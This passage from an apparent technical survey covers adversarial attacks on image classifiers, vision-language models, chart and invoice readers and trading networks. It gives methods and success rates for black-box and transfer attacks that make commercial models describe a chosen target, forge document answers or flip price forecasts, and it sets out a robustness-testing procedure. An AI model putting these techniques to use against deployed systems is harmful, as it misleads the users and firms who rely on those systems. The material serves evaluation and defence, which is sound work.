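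These yes-or-no answers can estimate the best direction about as well as scores can. If the boundary is flat nearby, a step along the estimate moves away from the boundary about √(2B/πn) times as far as an equal step in the best direction, where B is the number of queries and n is the number of pixel values. For 100 queries and 150,528 values, this ratio is 2.1 percent. The score-based estimate that compares pairs of images reaches 1.8 percent with the same number of queries, because it uses two for each direction. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack are therefore needed because it starts far away and has to find the boundary again in every round.

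The published formula sets the length of each random change to the distance to the clean image divided by n. At an L2 distance of 10, that is about 0.00004 brightness levels per value. If a service accepts only 8-bit files, rounding turns all the copies into practically the same image, so a tester has to use changes of around one level and accept a cruder estimate.

Bisection also requires the model to give the same answer to the same image every time. One stray answer makes the search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs. Vision-language models that choose their words partly at random pose the same problem.

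### The cost of missing scores

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median of the largest pixel change, in brightness levels, that each attack still needed.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any error | HopSkipJump, any error | Boundary Attack, chosen class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 | 157 | 84 |
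| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 152 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 83 | 23 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had fooled the classifier within a budget of 0.05 (13 levels) on just under half the images. Square Attack, which uses the scores, fooled a ResNet-50 within that budget after 73 queries on average. In the 2026 tests by Krone and colleagues, it took a little over 200 queries on two other ImageNet networks. These tests used different images, but hiding the scores seems to multiply the number of queries by at least five, and probably by more than ten on ResNet-50.

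A low query limit affects the two kinds of attack very differently. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) allows both HopSkipJump and Square Attack 500 queries in most of its tests. On a 224 × 224 image with the original settings, HopSkipJump would complete only two or three rounds within that limit, so a poor result would be weak evidence of how it would perform with more queries.

In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared label-only and score-based attacks more directly. They attacked a model that rates whether another model's answer is correct. On clean images, it rated a correct answer above a wrong one 65.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With the number of queries capped, HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reduced this to 60.1 percent, and a score-based attack reduced it to 48.0 percent. Images perturbed to fool the answering model, with no queries to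 the rating model, reduced it to 57.1 percent. The difference between 57.1 and 60.1 percent is too small to rank those two attacks, but the label-only queries clearly helped very little.

Forcing a chosen class is harder still, as the last column of the table shows. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for a pattern of pluses and minuses, one per pixel value, and then reduces the pattern's strength. The hard part is finding a pattern that reaches the wanted class, however strongly it is applied. On ImageNet, only 10.1 percent of patterns built from the difference between the clean image and an example of the wanted class reached that class. When the example came from another class, only 0.5 percent reached the wanted class.

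GuidedRay therefore generates varied patterns from examples of the wanted class and tests each with one query before using more queries on any of them. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared at every limit from 500 to 5,000 queries. The problem does not arise with a two-class chart model.

### Why a perturbation works on another model

Perturbations carry over from a surrogate model to the target because models trained for the same task learn similar patterns, and these patterns do not need to match closely. Suppose the best directions on the two models have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A step along the surrogate's direction then changes the target's margin about a tenth as much as an equal step along the target's own best direction. Estimating an equally good direction from the target's scores would take about 3,000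 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image.

An attacker can use a larger budget or average the loss over several surrogates to avoid relying on quirks unique to one surrogate. A perturbation that fools all the surrogates is more likely to exploit something they share with the target.

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes to attack. Attackers instead use a public image encoder such as CLIP as a surrogate, and try to perturb a picture so that its embedding (the encoder's output) matches that of something else. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues compared matching the embedding of a target caption with matching the embedding of a picture generated from that caption. They then tested the perturbed images on open models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, without using those models' weights.

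A very high score on the surrogate can be a sign that a perturbation will not transfer. On one CLIP encoder, an image perturbed to match a caption had a similarity of 0.57 with the caption, while a picture generated from the caption had only 0.31. Perturbing the image to match that picture instead gave 0.30. Xie, Bie and colleagues later ran both methods on five open models in *Chain of Attack*, and matching the picture scored higher on four of them.

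Zhao and colleagues also combined transfer with queries. They measured how similar the model's reply was to the sentence they wanted, and used that similarity to estimate a gradient. Even without scores, a system that returns free text therefore gives an attacker more information than one that returns a single label.

### Chain of Attack

Chain of Attack (Xie et al., 2025) captions the perturbed image again at every step, combines the image's embedding with the caption's, and pulls the result towards the target and away from the original. Xie and colleagues used one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of PGD. The models attacked were again open ones, which they treated as black boxes and asked to describe each image.

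A language model gave each reply 1 point if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither the target nor the original, and 0 if it still described the original.

| Success (%) | Targeted | Fooled at all |
|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2 | 98.9 |
| SmallCap | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.5 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 12.3 | 24.3 |

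The targeted column probably overstates success on LLaVA. The paper's formula averages the judge's points, so a reply that matches neither text counts as half a success. For both LLaVA models and all five attacks that Xie and colleagues compared, the targeted figure is 51 to 60 percent of the "fooled" figure, as the formula would give if nearly every success were a half. If so, LLaVA gave the target description for fewer than 1 percent of the images. The "fooled" figures are more reliable, because the weakest attack on the smaller LLaVA model scored only 3.0 percent, so the judge can't have often counted the model as fooled when it wasn't.

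### Attacks on commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested closed commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. At each of 300 steps, their M-Attack randomly crops between half and all of the perturbed image and enlarges the crop to full size. It then moves the crop's embedding towards that of a crop from the target image, averaging over three CLIP encoders.

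The crops matter most. Without them, the perturbed image came closest to the target picture on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often. This is probably because a perturbation for one fixed view can depend on exactly how an encoder divides the image, while with random crops it has to work at many positions and sizes. Rotating and shifting the image also helped, but changing its colours helped much less. Success fell by about 40 percent with one surrogate instead of three.

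In February 2026, some of the same researchers released an improved version, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The paper now includes tests on GPT-6 and other recent models. The researchers found that two crops sharing less than 80 percent of their area gave almost unrelated gradients, because the surrogates cut an image into fixed patches and a small shift changes what each patch contains. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. If the crop-specific parts of those gradients are unrelated, averaging cuts their variance to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also uses two extra pictures similar to the target, and four encoders with different patch sizes.

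Both papers used 100 pairs of photographs for their main tests and a budget of 16/255. The commercial model described the perturbed image and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success. Both papers also checked the description of the perturbed image for keywords that people had written for the target picture.

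| Result at 16/255 (%) | Attack | Judged a success | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 78 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 69 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 61 | 70 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 99 | 48 |

An older attack with the same budget scored 3 percent or less on all six models, so false successes from the judge are rare. Success rates depend heavily on the budget. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o fell from 95 percent to 82 percent when the budget was reduced to 8/255, and to 26 percent at 4/255. On three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44 to 51 percent of images at 8/255 and on at most 20 percent at 4/255.

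Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95 percent on GPT-4o to 40 percent on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from two papers that used different judges, so the exact changes are uncertain. Reasoning did not help much. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 percent of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose responses sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts but still described the target.

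Small differences between these figures mean little, because a rate of 60 percent measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points. The M-Attack-V2 paper gives 60, 68 and 69 percent for GPT-6 Astra in different tables, and 58, 72 and 76 percent for GPT-6 Luna, under what appear to be the same settings. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all of the newer tests, including those on its own answers.

The choice of surrogates can greatly change the result. Against Claude 3.7, a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70 percent of images, while three other pairs of encoders succeeded on 5 to 16 percent. Against GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair was the least successful of the four. A tester who had tried only one of the other three pairs might have concluded that Claude 3.7 was robust. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, unless the tester has tried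 several different kinds of surrogates.

### What a changed description proves

The last two columns of the table show how much the results depend on scoring. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 69 percent of the images and all the keywords for 20 percent. If the target picture shows a child eating cake, a description that mentions any child matches one keyword. The keyword score also doesn't measure whether the model still describes the original picture, and a description that mixes the original and the target can pass a similarity threshold of 0.3.

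A wrong answer to a fixed question is stronger evidence. A tester could ask whether the line in each chart rises or falls, keep only the charts that the model reads correctly when clean, and count how many answers become wrong after the attack. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show how many answers become wrong without an attack. The tests of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 asked for descriptions, so their success rates don't measure how often a model would get a particular chart reading wrong. A perturbation that makes a model describe a different scene might well disrupt such a reading too, but a tester would need to measure that separately.

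### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

A service that returns no scores may still filter its answers by a hidden confidence score. In experiments from August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to shift models' confidence without changing their answers. They attacked four open vision-language models on three sets of questions, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured confidence in seven ways.

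On clean images, a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 72 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, this fell to 9 percent or less, so the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. In one case, accuracy among the answers that passed a confidence filter fell from 74 percent to 18 percent.

These results assume a powerful attacker who had the model's weights and knew which answers were correct. An attacker who didn't know which answers were correct could instead lower high confidence and raise low confidence. On the two confidence measures that allowed a fair test of this, a correct answer then received higher confidence than an incorrect one 29 to 44 percent of the time, which is still worse than guessing.

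Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbations as "small but not invisible". They were comparable, by the LPIPS measure, to cropping the image by two pixels and resizing it, and a person could see them on close inspection in a minority of images.

The perturbations transferred only weakly to other models, and no single perturbation worked across many images. The study therefore shows a risk for anyone who deploys a model with public weights, but not that an outsider could manipulate the hidden confidence of a closed service. M-Attack probably transfers better because it changes what the picture appears to show, which different models represent in similar ways, and because its perturbation budget is usually twice as large.

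## Testing systems that read charts and documents

Charts are convenient for testing because software draws them from tables of numbers. A tester who has the table can often compute the correct answer to a question about the chart, whereas people have to label photographs. The chart must still contain the information needed to answer the question.

### Naming, forecasting and answering questions

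Naming a chart's type is ordinary image classification. In *A Comparative Study of CNNs and Vision-Language Models for Chart Image Classification*, Côme, Devanne and colleagues collected 25,000 images of 25 chart types. The best network they trained on these images classified 96.8 percent of charts correctly. The best vision-language model, a version of LLaVA not trained on the task, classified 65.3 percent correctly and mistook 79 of 200 area charts for line charts.

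These figures are for unaltered images, but they point to a problem for attack tests. "Bar chart" and "ordered bar chart" are separate classes, so an attack that swaps them counts as a success even though it does little harm. Testers should merge such classes or decide beforehand which confusions matter.

In *Trading via Image Classification*, Cohen, Balch and Veloso (2020) drew candlestick charts of large American companies' shares and used three standard trading rules to label them. A candlestick chart shows each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices as a box with thin lines at its ends. One rule gives a buy signal when the price rises back above a band two standard deviations below its 20-day average. From images of only 30 × 30 pixels, classifiers recovered two of the rules with about 95 percent accuracy and the third, more complicated rule with about 80 percent. The rules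 use only closing prices, so a tester can compute the correct label from the price table.

A price chart does not show tomorrow's price, so a model can read the chart perfectly and still forecast wrongly. An attack that changes the forecast therefore shows that someone can control the output, but not that the model misread the chart.

Questions about a chart or document usually have an answer on the page. The usual score for charts, relaxed accuracy, accepts any number within 5 percent of the correct one. This tolerance can hide a successful attack. Suppose a chart shows sales of 100 one year and 103 the next, and a perturbation makes the model read 103 and then 100. Both readings are within 5 percent, so both count as correct, even though the model has read a rise as a fall. A tester who cares about the trend should ask the model directly whether sales rose or fell.

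### Noise, damage and misleading design

Blur, fading and speckle can also make a model misread a chart, but nobody chooses them to fool it. In chart tests by Moured and colleagues, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answered 87.8 percent of questions correctly on clean charts, 85.5 percent at the easy level of damage, 75.2 percent at medium and 49.9 percent at hard.

The hard level is the strongest damage under which at least one of the 42 human participants could still answer, so most people would fail there too. These results help predict how well a model will read bad scans, but they are little help in predicting how it will handle perturbations chosen to fool it.

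A misleading chart distorts accurate numbers through its design. In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) had a language model redesign bar and line charts to suggest a particular wrong answer, for instance by turning an axis upside down or giving it a logarithmic scale. Across 19 models, accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on charts from the same collection as the examples given to the attacking model, and by 11.9 points on charts from other collections. On the first group of charts, the intended wrong answer replaced a correct one only 11.2 percent of the time. The redesigned charts also misled people, whereas pixel noise usually leaves a chart's meaning clear to a human reader.

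Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, compared ten models' answers to 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading design. Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, and axes that did not start at zero significantly changed those of seven. The models answered on a seven-point scale, so a significant change could be a shift from "slightly larger" to "much larger". The test shows that a design influences a model's answers, but doesn't measure how often those answers are wrong.

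### The gold-price study

Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, tested white-box attacks on networks that use images to predict whether gold's closing price will be higher the next day. The data are daily prices and trading volumes from the Shanghai Gold Exchange between September 2005 and August 2025. Software turns each window of 15 trading days into two greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels. One is a price chart with volume bars below it. The other is a grid of 15 technical indicators, such as moving averages, over the 15 days, with each value shown as a shade of grey.

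Tiny price movements are close to random, so the main test keeps only windows followed by a move of at least 0.6 percent. That leaves 1,380 windows for training, 240 for choosing when to stop training, and the 279 most recent for testing. A trader could not apply this filter, because it depends on the next day's price.

Ma scores the forecasts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

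TP and TN are the numbers of rises and falls that the network forecasts correctly. FP is the number of falls it forecasts as rises, and FN is the number of rises it forecasts as falls. An MCC of 1 means every forecast is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every forecast is wrong. If rises and falls are equally common and the network is wrong equally often on both, MCC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an MCC of 0.10 corresponds to 55 percent accuracy.

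The study compares a small network with ResNet-18, a larger one pretrained to classify photographs. A network can take one image or both. If it takes both, the images are either stacked as two channels or go through separate branches whose results are combined at the end. The attack is ten steps of PGD. The scores are averages over eight training runs.

| Network and input | Image attacked | No attack | 0.25/255 | 1/255 |
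|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, price chart | price chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small, indicators | indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| Small, both stacked | price chart | 0.089 | 0.030 | −0.104 |
| Small, both stacked | indicators | 0.089 | 0.033 | −0.094 |
| Small, both stacked | both | 0.089 | −0.014 | −0.317 |
| Small, separate branches | price chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small, separate branches | indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
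| Small, separate branches | both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, price chart | price chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18, indicators | indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, separate branches | price chart | 0.095 | −0.211 | −0.774 |
| ResNet-18, separate branches | indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, separate branches | both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

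The ResNet-18 that read the indicators got nearly every forecast wrong when the attack was limited to a quarter of a brightness level. The same limit cut the small network's score on the price chart by about half, and a limit of one full level pushed it below chance.

Separate branches protected the small network well when the attacker could change only the indicators, because the branch for the price chart still received a clean image. Most of that protection disappeared when the attacker could change both images, although the score fell less than it did with stacked images. In ResNet-18, separate branches hardly helped if the attacker could change the indicators.

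The clean scores are too low to show much forecasting skill. With 279 test days, a single run's MCC would have a standard error of about 0.06 from chance alone, so 0.082 is not clearly above zero. Averaging eight runs reduces this error only partly, because all eight use the same training and test days. The fall from 0.082 to −0.999 therefore mostly measures how easily an attacker can control the network.

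Making every forecast wrong also requires knowing the next day's price movement, because the attack pushes each forecast away from the correct answer. A real attacker wouldn't know that answer but could still push every forecast towards "rise", which would be a more realistic test. Ma presents the attack as a check on how sensitive the images and networks are, and makes no claim about a realistic attacker in the gold market.

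The quarter-level result would also disappear if the attacker had to save the images as 8-bit files, because rounding would return the score to 0.082. The one-level result is more relevant in practice, and ResNet-18 does just as badly at that level, but the images would still need to be saved and rescored.

The small network may be more vulnerable than the table suggests. The attack takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The attack starts from the clean image and has no restarts. More steps, larger steps and a margin loss might lower the scores further, including the 0.084 that looks like the best result for separate branches.

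### An earlier test on candlestick patterns

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that recognised eight named patterns in exchange-rate data, such as the "morning star", which traders take as a sign that a fall is ending. The network's input was a grid of numbers computed from the prices, rather than a drawn chart. Software scaled the prices to between 0 and 1, turned each into an angle, and filled the grid with the cosine of the sum of every pair of angles. The grid is like an image, but its diagonal holds enough information to recover the scaled prices.

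The attack made small random changes to the diagonal, recovered the prices and rebuilt the grid. It succeeded on 70.9 percent of examples, with rates for individual patterns ranging from 34 to 94 percent. After the network was retrained on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples, the attack succeeded on 62.6 percent.

In some of these successful attacks, the network may be right to change its answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a small price change can turn a rising bar into a falling one, which destroys the pattern. Since fixed rules define the patterns, a tester can apply those rules to the altered prices and discard any example whose correct label has changed.

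### Forged answers from documents

An attack on a document reader can aim for a particular answer. In *Counterfeit Answers* (December 2025), Pintore, Pintor and colleagues attacked Donut and Pix2Struct, two models that answer questions from a page image without a separate text-recognition step. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attacker had the model's weights, knew the questions in advance, and tried to force replies such as "No Answer" or "Unclear".

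The attack uses PGD to perturb either the whole page or a square patch in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15 percent as long as the page's shorter side. An attack on several questions succeeds only if every reply matches its target exactly.

| Model and area changed | Budget (brightness levels) | One question | More than one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, whole page | 8 | nearly 100% | falls gradually |
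| Pix2Struct, patch | 96 | almost 100% | falls, and is generally lower than for the whole page |
| Donut, whole page | 32 | just under 80% | near zero from two questions on |
| Donut, patch | 96 | under 20% | near zero from two questions on |

Attacking Donut required a different loss as well as a larger budget. The usual training loss stopped improving before the model gave the wanted answer. Pintore and colleagues instead measured how far the logit of each word-piece in that answer was below the largest logit, and used the average gap as the loss. The gap is zero if the wanted word-piece already has the largest logit. Suppose the answer has two word-pieces, the first already has the largest logit, and the second has a logit of 6 when the largest is 9. The loss is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and the attack concentrates on the second word-piece.

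Both models resize and rescale a page before reading it, and Pix2Struct also writes the question across the top. Pintore and colleagues rebuilt these steps so that they could compute gradients through them, but did not let the attacker change the question's text. They then saved each altered page, reloaded it and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model, so the reported successes include the effects of saving and resizing.

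The claim that the whole-page changes are imperceptible is less convincing. Many people notice changes of 16 levels in photographs, and a white page has little texture to hide noise, so changes of 32 levels would probably be visible. A patch with changes of up to 96 levels is easier to see, but someone might take it for a stamp. The target replies in the experiments were harmless phrases. The same method should work for replacing an amount to be paid, which would be more serious, but the experiments didn't test this.

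A second version of the attack aims for any wrong answer and takes only one step. Its success rate is harder to interpret because the formula counts every answer that differs from the correct one, even if the model was already wrong before the attack. On the clean invoices, average similarity to the correct answers was only 51 percent for Pix2Struct and 41 percent for Donut, so errors that existed before the attack could account for much of the success rate.

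The attacks mostly left the answers to other questions about the same page unchanged. This makes a forgery harder to notice, but it also limits the attacker, who has to know the exact question. Pintore and colleagues expected a perturbation computed over several questions to change the answers to new ones too, but found that it did not.

Both this study and the gold-price study gave the attacker the model's weights, so neither shows how many queries an attacker without them would need. Pintore and colleagues leave black-box tests to future work. Transfer attacks that succeed on photographs may not succeed on charts, because a chart reading may depend on the exact height of one bar. If a chart classifier returns scores, a tester could measure how many queries an attack needs by running Square Attack on saved chart images.

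### Changing the data instead of the pixels

An attacker who can change the data behind a chart doesn't need to alter the image, because the charting software will draw the false numbers as a clean picture with no suspicious noise. Studies of automated trading show how small such changes can be, although the models in those studies take numbers as input, not charts.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues attacked three networks that used 25 minutes of share prices to forecast whether the price would rise over the next five minutes. The attacker controls the data feed and tries to make the networks always forecast a rise. Live prices change too quickly to compute a new perturbation each time, so the attacker prepares a single one from past data and adds it to all incoming prices.

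The perturbation averaged 0.02 percent of the share price, or about 3.6 cents on a $141 share. It made the networks forecast a rise in more than 92 percent of cases on average, although the price actually rose in half of them. Random changes of the same size changed the proportion of rise forecasts by no more than two percentage points on average.

For IBM and Apple shares, a perturbation computed on one network made another give the forecast the attacker wanted 93 to 95 percent of the time. The three networks used the same code to prepare the data, which probably made the perturbations transfer more easily than they would between the networks of competing firms.

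*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can only place orders on the exchange. The paper's networks take as input the average price of the best current offers to buy and sell, weighted by the number of shares in each. If buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.02, the average is $9.01. An extra offer to sell 100 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.0105, even if nobody trades.

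For Ford shares, orders worth an average of about $24,000 lowered one network's accuracy from 36.6 to 7.2 percent, while random orders worth more than $2 million lowered it only to 33.1 percent. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. As in the gold-price study, the network barely beat chance before the attack, and the attacker needed to know the correct forecast. A more realistic version used a fixed pattern of orders, prepared in advance on a different network. Of the forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the one the attacker wanted, between 11.9 and 40.5 percent switched to the attacker's choice, depending on the networks.

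The exchange accepts only whole shares, which limits the attack in the same way that whole brightness levels limit an attack on a saved image. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time and had fewer orders, so each extra share moved the average by a larger step. The attack lowered the same network's accuracy by 29 points on Ford but by only eight on Nvidia.

The number of pixels a price change moves the line depends on the chart's scale. Suppose a chart's price panel is 192 pixels high and covers a 4 percent price range. One pixel then represents about 0.02 percent of the price, so the perturbation Nehemya and colleagues used would move the line by about one pixel, which is enough to exceed an L-infinity budget of 8 intensity levels at the line's edge. If the panel covered a 20 percent range instead, the same perturbation would move the line by only a fifth of a pixel and might vanish when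 the software draws the chart.

A tester cannot infer that a system is robust to false data because it passed a pixel test, or that it is robust to pixel noise because it passed a data test. Most patterns of pixel noise cannot come from charting any set of prices, so a test that changes only the data does not cover them.

Altered data can also change which charts a system recommends. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations*, Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues (2024) tested MultiVision, a system that recommends charts for a table. They blanked out one life-expectancy value in a table of 693 rows. MultiVision then treated the whole column as categories instead of numbers, and its top recommendations became charts about 30 times wider than high that showed no useful pattern.

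In another test, a network placed 178 wines on a scatterplot based on 13 chemical measurements. Fujiwara and colleagues changed each measurement slightly to find which one moved a wine's point most. This takes as few as 14 queries. A large change to that single measurement moved the point from one grape variety's cluster to another's. In both cases, a model that reads the resulting chart correctly would still mislead its user, because the chart represents the real data poorly.

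### Using the source table as a check

If the source table is available, a program can use it to compute an answer, such as whether sales rose, without reading the chart. Comparing that answer with the model's reveals many errors, but the table has to be a copy that the attacker could not change.

| What the attacker changes | What a person sees | What a trusted table reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | the original chart, perhaps with faint noise | the model's answer does not match the data |
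| Design | a misleading picture of accurate numbers | the model's answer does not match the data |
| Data | an ordinary chart of false numbers | the chart itself does not match the data |

Comparing a chart with its table won't reveal an alteration if both were changed to match. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues left altered values out of their study because detecting them would require the original table or outside evidence.

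Nehemya and colleagues suggest checking live prices by comparing feeds from several brokers. This costs more, and unaltered feeds can disagree because of delays or technical errors. A difference of 0.02 percent might look like one of those errors, so a trader has to choose between missing small attacks and discarding good data.

A recipient with a trusted table can also check the image itself by redrawing the chart with the same software and comparing the two files pixel by pixel. A different font or software version can cause harmless differences, but some images have a structure that noise would break. The indicator images in the gold-price study, for example, come from a 15 × 15 grid enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, so each cell should be a block of one shade about 17 pixels wide. If neighbouring pixels inside a block differ, something changed the image after it was drawn.

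Scanned invoices and charts in old reports often have no source table to check a system's output against. Testers can still look for disagreements with a second system, but the same perturbation may cause both to make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the original numbers.

### A test procedure

The following procedure measures pixel attacks on a chart reader:

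1. **Render.** Draw the charts from known tables, keep the tables and the drawing code, and compute the correct answers from the numbers. Save and reload each clean chart, and record which ones the model answers correctly.
2. **Attack.** Run the chosen attack at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. Make a second set of charts with random noise of the same size.
3. **Save.** Write every altered chart to an 8-bit PNG file.
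4. **Reload.** Open the files through the same resizing and other preparation steps that the real system uses. Before those steps, check that the saved pixels are still within budget.
5. **Rescore.** Put the original question to an unmodified copy of the model.
6. **Compare.** Check each answer against the source table, and report wrong trends separately from small errors in numbers.

Suppose the model answers 180 of 200 clean charts correctly. The attack makes 120 of those answers wrong before the images are saved, and 105 wrong after they are saved and reloaded. The attack success rate to report is 105/180 = 58 percent, not the 67 percent measured before saving. Random noise of the same size causes only two errors, so general image damage explains very little of the attack's success. Robust accuracy is 75/200 = 37.5 percent.

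A test of false data needs its own limit on the size of the change and its own correct answers. The tester changes the numbers by a stated amount, such as 0.02 percent of each price, and redraws the chart. Even a change that small can turn a rise from 100.00 to 100.01 into a fall, so the tester should recompute the correct answer from the altered table. The tester should count the attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same and the model's answer became wrong. A model that correctly reports a false price has not misread the chart, so the tester should count that failure separately, when measuring how often false data gets through the whole system.

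## Training a model to resist perturbations

Adversarial training perturbs training images to fool the model and trains it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 using their one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues later replaced that attack with PGD. Nearly all of the most robust image classifiers now use some version of adversarial training.

### One training step

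Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the model, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for a perturbation within the budget. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so training approximates it with a short attack. Each step has three parts:

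1. Take a batch of N images, hold the weights fixed, and run PGD on every image from a random starting point.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images against their original labels.
3. Hold the perturbations δ_i fixed and update the weights: θ ← θ − η × (1/N) × Σ ∇_θ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i), where η is the learning rate.

The update makes these perturbations out of date, so the next batch needs new ones.

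In the linear chart example, the model assigns "rising" a probability of 0.82 on a clean rising chart and 0.26 after an attack of one brightness level. The size of a weight update is proportional to one minus this probability, so the attacked chart changes the weights about four times as much as the clean one. The attack also changes the direction of the update. On a clean rising chart, the update to the weight w_i is proportional to the pixel's brightness x_i, while on an attacked one it is proportional to x_i − ε × sign(w_i). The extra term pulls every weight towards zero. A weight starting near zero will grow only if the pixel's average brightness differs between rising and falling charts by more than about 2ε, or two brightness levels here. The model therefore stops relying on fainter patterns, even if they predict the label well.

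A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to each update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at nine times the compute of an ordinary update. The total is less than eleven times, probably because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and so takes less compute than a training step.

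One-step attacks take much less computation than multi-step attacks, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that networks trained on them alone were not robust enough against PGD. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) use one-step attacks on shrunken images for most of the training, then finish with a short stage of three-step attacks on full-size images. For a medium-sized network, shrinking the images to 112 × 112 pixels cut the computation to a quarter, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

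### The price in clean accuracy

A model that gives up faint but useful patterns will usually make more mistakes on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where Bunzel could find a published figure for exactly the same architecture, the robust models lost an average of 4.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and 7.9 points with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at 8/255.

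These comparisons mix different training recipes. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a cleaner comparison because it trained three ImageNet networks both normally and for robustness. It put the accuracy loss at about 10 points, although RobustBench's figures for the robust versions imply 8 or 9.

TRADES, a method from 2019, makes the trade adjustable. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

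The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities change under attack, and is zero if they stay the same. For the chart above, the clean loss is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.69. With β = 5, the total is 0.2 + 5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.7, so training mostly penalizes changes in the model's answer under attack.

A larger β is expected to increase robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, but it can lower both. Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Clean accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.1 percent, and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 71.2 to 70.7 percent. The best value was 3, whereas earlier work on a different architecture had settled on 5, so β is worth tuning on each model.

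Some methods reduce the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and RobustBench lists it with 95.2 percent clean and 69.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training with very small perturbations, of half a brightness level, raised the clean accuracy of some transformer networks but lowered that of convolutional ones.

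### Overfitting and the need for data

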